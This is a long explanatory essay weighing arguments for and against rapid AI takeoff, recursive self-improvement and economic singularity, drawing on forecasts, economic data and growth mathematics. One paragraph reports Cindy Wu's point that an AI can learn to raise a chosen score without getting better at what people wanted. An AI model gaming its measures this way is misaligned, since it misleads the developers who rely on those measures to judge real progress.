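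The calendar time is roughly the years of human work divided by the speedup. Four years of work would take almost ten months at five times the normal speed and about two months at 25 times. Because the speed rises gradually between the two milestones, the forecasters' simulation gives about four months. The 19 years also shrink to about four months and the 95 years to about two. The median forecast for the whole sequence is about a year.

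The estimated speed-ups account for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only about five times as fast, because the company would still have to wait for experiments and decide which to run next.

For the SAR, they start with researchers who think 30 times as fast. Each hour of thought then has a thirtieth of the usual computing power available, which they guess would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of normal, for a speed-up of about seven times. They multiply this by three for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. They then reduce the result to account for the copies' shared blind spots, which gives an overall speed-up of about 26 times.

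These inputs are weak. The estimated effect of having less computing power comes from their adjustment of an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, and the estimated value of better researchers comes partly from a survey of eight friends. They also tried multiplying separate guesses about each advantage, which gave a speed-up of 417, but rejected it because it felt too high. A third method, based on input from five current or former employees of AI companies, gave a speed-up of 24.

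The human-only times are also guesses. The forecasters get 19 years by supposing that automating an average researcher at the company takes ten years of research and reaching the SAR takes five more, a 1.5-fold increase in total research. They define the next gap as twice as large, so total research must grow by another factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34. They calculate that this case corresponds to an r of about 4, far higher than the values in the table of doublings above. They use higher values than Davidson because they put more weight on AI becoming better at research, as well as cheaper.

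Their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the one-year takeoff is the middle of a very wide range. The starting date was also uncertain. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, and *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding another three to five years later.

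### From mathematics to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In November 2026 he changed his mind, largely because of what AI had done in mathematics. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. Patel expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030.

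In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel agrees with Ord that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

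He thinks this weakness will matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and settling conjectures is only part of that, while AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain them. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers had already discovered its main component, attention, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that kept combining known ideas might find many such improvements.

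However, a computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, but nobody can check in the same way whether a new training method will make a much larger model more intelligent. Cindy Wu objected on X that before AI can improve a score, somebody has to choose a score worth improving. If the choice is bad, the AI can learn to raise the score without getting better at what people wanted. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI cannot cheat.

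In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that AI research already has good measures. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argues that real improvements tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it turned out to work for generating images too.

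His reply about data is more specific. He and his collaborators compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in anything else. An AI that was good only at machine learning might therefore be able to do this work too. But the study covered public datasets, so it is weaker evidence about the private data that companies use to teach models specialized skills.

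Predicting unseen text is the easiest of Patel's measures to check, but it leaves a lot out. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. AI could therefore improve this score very quickly while people still had to work out what the second stage should teach and how to test it.

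Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for a similar difficulty. They gave a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would require new science, perhaps because it is easier to check whether code passes its tests than whether research is valuable. They guessed that people alone would need about five years to solve this problem, or about one year with superhuman coders making research five times as fast.

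## The case against any takeoff

People who expect no takeoff make two arguments. The first is that machine intelligence will not grow explosively, because each improvement will be harder to find than the last. The second is that even if AI becomes extremely capable, the world will still change slowly, because people and organisations are slow to change.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists three predictions that many AI researchers make together: AI will soon automate the building of better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Doubts about explosive growth apply to the second prediction, and doubts about organisations apply to the third. Someone could reject the third and still expect a takeoff in what AI can do.

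### What an intelligence explosion would require

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes what enthusiasts expect to happen next. He analyses the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate, and that this growth will last until it causes a fundamental break in human history.

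That break would take a lot of growth. Two defenders he cites, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, have in mind intelligence at least 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Chalmers considered a machine as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the increase would still take 20 years.

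A short burst of growth would therefore not be enough. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at a pace that looked exponential or even faster, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad thinks the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is so unusual that its defenders need very strong evidence, and that they have not produced any. He does not claim that such an explosion is impossible.

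### Harder ideas and slow steps

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easy fish first, and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in power about every two years only because companies put far more people and money into the research.

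Having machines do the research would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in productivity compounds into a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

But the chip figures support his case less than they seem to. Chip power doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research increased 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore went with about five doublings of chip power. This ratio is *r* in the equation for the software loop, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If chips had been able to do all the research on chips, and nothing else had been scarce, their progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Research on AI software may give much poorer returns, but to rule out an explosion, a sceptic has to show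 how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can make the whole algorithm at most ten times as fast. Better hardware also depends on mines, factories and power supplies, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This objection is strongest against a fast takeoff that needs new chips. A software explosion would use existing chips, but it would still have to wait for experiments.

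Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

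However, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in Elo, but its expected score ratio against a fixed opponent grows tenfold each decade. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, so the finding does not show that intelligence grows linearly.

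Thorstad's criticism of earlier arguments is more convincing. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the first years of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example is weak evidence about intelligence in general.

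Thorstad makes a good case against assuming that self-improvement would continue through a thousandfold increase in intelligence. He has less to say against the more modest forecasts people now make. In Erdil's version of the software loop, ten years of progress happen in six months, and Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which a software explosion fades. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

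### Naam's estimate of the loop

Ramez Naam had earlier criticised the word "singularity" for encouraging magical reasoning. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he estimates from current data that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all of the research without people. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he warns that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

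Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI, whose models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding test scores had suggested. Its researchers were also using 124 times as many tokens per person (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is about seven doublings of AI use per researcher, each accompanied by about 7% more experiments.

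This comparison shows that a huge increase in AI activity can have a small effect on research. But it is not a good measure of progress, because the number of experiments depends on how many chips a company has and does not measure whether researchers were choosing better experiments than before.

A common reply is that a company could run millions of AI researchers at once. Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (October 2026) that extra agents mostly add speed. They help a group solve many problems sooner but do much less to raise the difficulty of the hardest problem it can solve. If so, a million copies of a model that cannot invent the next transformer might not invent it either. Naam extrapolates his curves a very long way, to as many as a billion agents, and says there is less experimental data than he would like.

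Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, expects something similar. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that AI will become central to AI research, but that friction and repeated work will grow as companies add more agents. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he fully agrees with researchers who think models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He thinks this will make it much easier to experiment with new models but will not make the models dramatically different in nature.

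The sceptics disagree about whether AI progress has already accelerated. Naam saw no sign of it in September. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded in November that progress had accelerated, but that each further unit of it cost more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found an acceleration at Anthropic that month and guessed that AI had caused most of it. Naam's point about acceleration therefore looks weaker than it did in September. The rising cost is still a problem for anyone who expects an explosion, because progress would slow once companies could no longer raise their spending, unless AI did enough of the work to compensate.

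### AI as normal technology

The next argument is about organisations. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously, rather than a new species. They had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

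They separate stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as a better way to train models. Companies then turn it into products, and people and firms start to use them. Finally, organisations rearrange their work around the technology, which is when most of the economic gains arrive. A laboratory can speed up the first stage without speeding up the others much.

Electric power is the usual example. Many factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The larger gains came decades later, when owners put a motor on each machine and could arrange the factory around the flow of work.

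Better AI does not automatically shorten the slow process of testing drugs on patients. Suppose discovering a drug takes five years and testing it takes eight. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would arrive in eight years instead of 13, so medical progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan applied the same reasoning to office work. A year earlier, many people had expected the output of software companies to explode once AI wrote nearly all of their code. Many teams have since reached that point. They release software moderately faster, he writes, but it is unclear how much their users benefit, and companies still need software engineers. He expects this to be the normal pattern, with AI doing any task that people understand well enough to define, and people doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He therefore predicts no sudden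 change in most cognitive jobs, even when AI can do 100% of the defined tasks.

The software example is useful because the industry adopted AI early and faced few legal barriers. But the example covers about a year, during which AI still could not do the work between tasks. Narayanan's prediction depends on AI remaining unable to do that work, and AI companies are trying to automate it too.

### The 2026 revision

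By late 2026 the position had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes.

They now doubt the research loop mainly because of the kind of work it involves. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, but they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

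Narayanan (2026) said in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The framework can explain why steadily improving AI would spread slowly, but it isn't evidence that the improvement will remain steady. Narayanan added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, a claim that doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement failing.

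Kapoor and colleagues also treat many of the delays as changeable. In their medical example, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests and whether regulators could work differently. Clinical trials take years partly because of biology and partly because of rules. A government that badly wanted the benefits of AI could change the rules, so today's delays are not a reliable guide to how long the same steps would take with much better AI.

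### Why slow sectors come to dominate

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2025 that the structure of the economy would limit how much AI could speed up growth. When one sector becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Sectors that improve slowly then make up more of the economy. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. Cowen pointed out that much of the American economy already consists of slow, inefficient sectors such as government, health care and education, which he expected to adopt AI late and use it badly. He guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth.

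A small example shows how strong this effect can be. An economy has 100 workers and makes two things, which people always want in equal amounts. At first, 50 workers make each. AI then makes one job more and more productive but leaves the other unchanged, and workers move to wherever they are needed.

| Productivity of the automated job | Workers in the automated job | Workers in the unchanged job | Total output |
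|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 182 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Even when half of all work no longer needs workers, output only doubles. The first tenfold improvement raises output by 82%, and the next by about 9%. If the workers could not change jobs, output would not rise at all, because 50 people would still be doing the unchanged half.

But people can replace some expensive things with cheap ones, which weakens the limit. If legal advice became free but haircuts did not, people might use far more legal advice. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin says that the outcome depends on how strongly demand responds when computing gets cheaper. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, they spend the same amount. Quiggin thinks computing has been close to this balance for decades, since information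 technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. If AI stays there too, it might transform coding and mathematics and leave many other fields largely as they are. If demand responds much more strongly, AI could take over a growing share of the economy.

The example also limits how much output can grow, but not how fast. A doubling spread over 20 years would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, which people would probably consider an extraordinary boom. Over five years, it would add about 15 points a year until the doubling was complete. Cowen's forecast therefore depends on slow adoption as well as on essential work that AI cannot do.

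### The economic record to late 2026

AI had made a visible difference to the American economy by late 2026, mostly through spending on data centres. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he estimates that the economy would have been only about 0.3% smaller if this spending had stayed on its earlier trend.

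The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its trend, but imports accounted for about one percentage point of that, and imports do not add to American output. The rise in share prices that came with the boom also encouraged people to spend more. Together, the two effects made GDP about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. The 0.6% is the total change in the size of the economy, so the annual effect on growth was smaller.

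Furman's simulation covers the demand created by building data centres but leaves out any gain from using them, so its figures don't measure how useful AI is. He discusses productivity separately and believes AI has begun to raise it slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion from data available around June. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was growing rapidly, though most firms used it lightly or not at all. Productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predated the spread of generative AI. They found small and mixed effects on jobs.

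Investors are nevertheless preparing for something much larger. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects about $10.3 trillion of American investment between 2025 and 2032, averaging 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be a larger share than the country spent on its canal, railway, electricity, highway or telecommunications booms. The projection shows how much people may bet on AI, and investors in several of those earlier booms lost heavily.

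### What the sceptics may be missing

The main reply to Cowen is that AI could automate more than half of all work. By the same reasoning, output could rise tenfold with 90% of work automated and a hundredfold with 99%. Most of the potential gain comes from automating the last few tasks. If AI took five years to get from 90% to 99%, output could grow by almost 60% a year, provided there were enough machines and materials.

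In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), investment buys computing power, which together with better algorithms lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The remaining human tasks hold back output, but there are fewer of them each year. The model can produce explosive growth despite these bottlenecks because it assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate the remaining tasks. Cowen and Narayanan doubt that assumption, and running the model cannot test it. However capable AI becomes, some work may also stay with people because customers insist on it or the law requires it.

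Another reply is that economic figures lag behind progress in the laboratories. The Federal Reserve economists themselves think that most of the transition is probably still ahead and that AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that well-defined coding tasks are a tiny part of the economy, so he would not expect much effect on output figures yet. He forecasts that AI good at AI research will bring as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that broadly capable systems will follow.

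The weak productivity figures are therefore compatible with both slow adoption and a takeoff that starts inside AI companies. They are harder to reconcile with Christiano's view that AI would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. Electricity may also be a poor guide to how quickly firms would adopt much better AI. Factories had to be rebuilt to get the most out of electric motors, but an AI that could do a whole job, including the poorly defined parts, might need little more preparation than a new remote employee.

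### Observations that would count against each side

The clearest evidence against Thorstad and Naam would be a company whose software improved faster and faster for a year or more while its staff and stock of chips stayed about the same. If either grew, the extra spending could explain the acceleration. Naam's view of parallel agents would also look wrong if very large groups regularly solved problems that small groups could not solve in any amount of time.

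If AI did practically all the research at the leading companies for two years, including choosing what to work on, and progress stayed at its old pace, it would be hard to keep expecting a software explosion from the same kind of AI. The same pace despite a high percentage of AI-written code would be much weaker evidence, because coding was never the only thing limiting research.

The best test of the normal-technology view would be productivity in the sectors that usually change slowest. If hospitals, schools, builders and government offices all became much more productive within a few years of AI becoming able to do their work, organisations would not be the obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A rise in GDP from building more data centres would not be evidence against their view.

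AI might one day be able to do nearly all cognitive work cheaply and legally, with robots able to do much of the physical work. If the world economy still grew at about 3% a year after a decade of this, that would be evidence against an economic takeoff. Today's growth figures cannot test this, because AI does not yet have those abilities and most firms barely use the ones it has.

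## Can growth run to a vertical asymptote?

In the strictest sense, a singularity is a quantity becoming infinite at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone working on intelligence explosions expects this. But many of them use equations that easily produce infinities, and some of the equations that best fit human history do too. The assumptions behind the infinities also affect how much growth to expect before the equations fail.

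### Where the finite date comes from

The basic equation is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the growing quantity, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. Moving every A to one side gives A^(−p) dA = k dt. Integrating both sides from a starting value A₀ gives, for any p other than 1:

**A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))**

If p is below 1, the bracket grows at a steady rate and A increases without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls. For example, A grows linearly if p is 0 and quadratically if p is 0.5. If p is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt).

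If p is above 1, the term (1−p)kt is negative, so the bracket shrinks at a steady rate until it reaches zero. The power outside the bracket is negative too, which means that A is one divided by a shrinking number. It becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at the time

**t\* = 1 / ((p−1) × the starting growth rate)**

The table applies these formulas to an economy of size 1 that starts out growing at 3% a year.

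| p | Size after 30 years | Size after 60 years | Year of the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | None |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.0 | None |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 333 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 100 | 67 |
| 2 | 10 | | 33 |

The economy with a p of 1.1 is heading for a vertical asymptote, but for 60 years it would be hard to distinguish from the exponential one. Each of its doublings takes 93% as long as the one before. If p is 2, each takes half as long, as in the earlier example of doublings in 24, 12 and 6 years. In both cases the doubling times add up to a finite number of years, which is the time until the asymptote.

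### Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down. The three thought people might be different, because they can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. The curve that best fitted their data was:

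**N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99**

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a p of about 2.01, so the percentage growth rate is almost proportional to the number of people. The term in brackets reaches zero 87% of the way through 2026, on Friday 13 November. David Roodman, writing for Coefficient Giving, takes the date as evidence that the prediction was tongue in cheek.

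The fit itself was impressive, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. This is how the formula compares with rounded United Nations estimates for the middle of each year:

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 14% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 3.7 times too high |

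For more than thirty years, population grew slightly ahead of the formula. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a paper in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead about halfway to the predicted date. It fell behind the formula in the mid-1990s. On November 13, 2026, a little over eight billion people were alive.

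The formula implied that population would grow by 3.8% a year in 2000 and by more than 15% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* says the formula failed because it left out finite resources. Resource limits are a reasonable objection to the prediction of an infinite population, but they probably don't explain why growth slowed when it did. Birth rates fell in most of the world while living standards rose, so food shortages were not the reason people had fewer children. Better technology had mostly led to more people in earlier centuries, but after the 1960s it increasingly led to richer people with smaller families.

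Even without that change, the formula would have failed. It makes the doubling time about half the time left before the asymptote, so by the middle of 2025 the population would have had to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. Von Foerster and his colleagues had treated births as a continuous flow that could speed up without limit, but people take years to grow up and have children.

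The date was also less certain than the three suggested when they gave a margin of error of five and a half years. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with its asymptote in 2100 and a slightly different exponent fits the same data reasonably well, so a hyperbola can fit past data closely without fixing the date of its asymptote.

### Why history accelerated

Von Foerster's team had offered only a loose explanation for the acceleration. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave a formal model with two parts. First, any number of people can use an idea at once, so a larger population has more inventors and improves everyone's technology faster. Second, technology limits how many people the land can support. Together these imply that the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size.

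Kremer found that this was roughly true for most of the last million years. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is important because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to a single history.

Growth rates were only roughly proportional to population, though, and some of the deviations were large. DeLong (1998) gives population growth of about 0.04% a year in the first millennium and about 0.5% a year between 1750 and 1850. The population was a little over four times as large in the later period, but its growth rate was more than eleven times as high. According to Kremer, the rough proportionality lasted until 1950.

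David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) applied a similar equation to gross world product between 10,000 BC and 2019. He added random shocks, using mathematics economists developed to price financial options, so that his model would produce a range of histories. In some simulations, output explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Roodman hoped the shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

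Roodman's preferred estimate of the exponent p was 1.55, so each doubling of output raised the growth rate by almost half. With 2019 as the starting point, the model's median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the probability of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10^69. These figures account for bad luck and for errors in the estimated constants, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

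Recent growth suggests the equation is at least out of date. If p is 1.55 and the asymptote is 28 years away, output should already be growing at about 6.5% a year. But it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the simple formula for t\* puts the asymptote at around 2070. Roodman noticed the same problem when he fitted the model to earlier data and compared its predictions with later output. Output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been surprisingly low since 1990. The industrial revolution therefore looks like more than a small deviation from one smooth curve, which somewhat supports Hanson's idea of separate growth modes.

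There is a theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity in economic output, though Ed Felten, in his post for Princeton CITP, knew of none for machine intelligence. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four. Investment is now four times as large, so in the next generation each input rises by four units, from two to six. Output reaches 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

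The standard growth model, which won Robert Solow a Nobel prize, avoids a vertical asymptote by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. The model therefore assumes steady growth rather than explaining it. Solow nevertheless mocked theories in which output would "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

A reply by one of Roodman's colleagues, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the steadier growth since about 1880. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, the population must grow just to keep economic growth steady. Economic growth accelerates only if extra output also leads to extra people, as it did for most of history.

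AI could restore that link. A company that earns more money can buy more chips and run more AI workers, without waiting for children to grow up. The failure of the 1960 prediction is therefore good evidence against infinite population but much weaker evidence against a new acceleration driven by AI.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such an acceleration in American economic data. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly, so his tests do not require anything to become infinite.

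The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus argued that this alone could not transform growth, because computing might remain a small part of the economy however cheap it became. Computing would come to dominate the economy only if people increased their purchases of it faster than its price fell, so that its share of spending rose. Quiggin thinks that for decades purchases have grown about as fast as prices have fallen.

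Most of Nordhaus's tests for a singularity were negative or ambiguous. Two were positive, because capital was receiving a growing share of national income and information technology was becoming a larger part of all capital. But both shares were rising so slowly that they would need about a century to reach the levels his theory required. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted this as evidence against an early singularity but did not believe some details of the model, including its persistently slow growth in physical capital. They added that even a singularity a century away would be one of the most important facts about the future.

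Nordhaus's tests are useful because they cover the whole economy, not just the fastest-improving part. But extending a trend in a straight line is a poor way to date an acceleration, since an accelerating process looks slow at first. His data also end before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so the same tests might give an earlier date today.

### Self-improving computers

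In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published the argument that computers doing their own research could make infinite progress in a finite time. Yudkowsky asked in 1999 whether he himself had been the first to suggest this.

In Solomonoff's example, which Ord retells, computer speed doubles on the same schedule as in Yudkowsky's. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year and so on, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years.

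On this schedule, the tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. Nobody could design, manufacture and install faster chips in two minutes. Chip research has also needed more and more workers and money to keep the same pace. Solomonoff's arithmetic is right, but the result depends on every part of the process speeding up along with the researchers.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

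With the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^p, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing that particular equation. If the rate of growth is some other function f(A), the time needed to climb a small distance dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives the date of the asymptote:

**t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity**

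If the total is finite, A becomes infinite at that date. If the total is infinite, A never gets there.

The second case includes some extremely fast growth. With dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but the integral has no finite value, so A is finite on every date. If A starts at 10 and time is in years, A reaches about 520 after one year, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three.

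Ord suggests how this could happen. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others share their discoveries, total progress might be proportional to A times the logarithm of A. He thinks only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and that a little duplicated work or a small increase in the difficulty of research would be enough to bring growth back below this level.

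Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the singularity, had made a similar suggestion in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He rejected the mathematical sense of the term. He preferred A log A because it avoids the asymptote, and he doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

### Loops made of steps

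All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately helped with the next. In practice, researchers have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*, a term that biologists use for populations and physicists for chain reactions.

If each generation takes at least some minimum time, growth has no vertical asymptote, however quickly the gains increase. Only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity in finite time, but if the same improvements arrive in steps of equal length, growth is only doubly exponential, as it is for dA/dt = A log A.

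Ord's theorem says that a loop made of steps reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times have a finite sum, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many stages.
2. The gains add up without limit.

Solomonoff's example meets both conditions. Shrinking the generation time towards zero is not enough to meet the first, as Felten's example of doubling times that shrink too slowly showed. Generations that take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on never lead to an asymptote, even if each one multiplies capability by an astronomical amount.

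In the opposite case, a process grows slowly for decades but still reaches infinity. Suppose the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which shrinks slightly faster, and the gains are 1 unit, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. Both conditions hold, so the process reaches infinity shortly before the end of year 101. But after 50 years its total gain is only about 69 units. So even if we knew that growth had an asymptote, we couldn't infer how fast it would be in the meantime.

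Human generation time could not shrink very far, but AI research has many loops of different lengths. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, to months for a better way to train models, to seconds for improvements to the software around a model. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of useful improvements unless the slower ones also advance. I find this convincing because it is hard to think of a way to train and test a much better model in an arbitrarily short time.

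In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev (2026) presents a separate model in which the length of the loop also limits speed. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, which is above 1 when a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. However productive the researchers are, the effect of an improvement can multiply by this number at most about once per cycle. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow about fourfold in a year. To go faster, a company would need shorter cycles or a higher reproduction number.

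### What would become infinite?

Even a completed singularity might be less dramatic than it sounds, depending on what A measures. In the usual model of the software loop, A measures efficiency, so an infinite A would give a company an unlimited number of AI workers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord's most precise name for this is a "labour explosion".

Efficiency might not solve every problem either. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current methods work well on other tasks.

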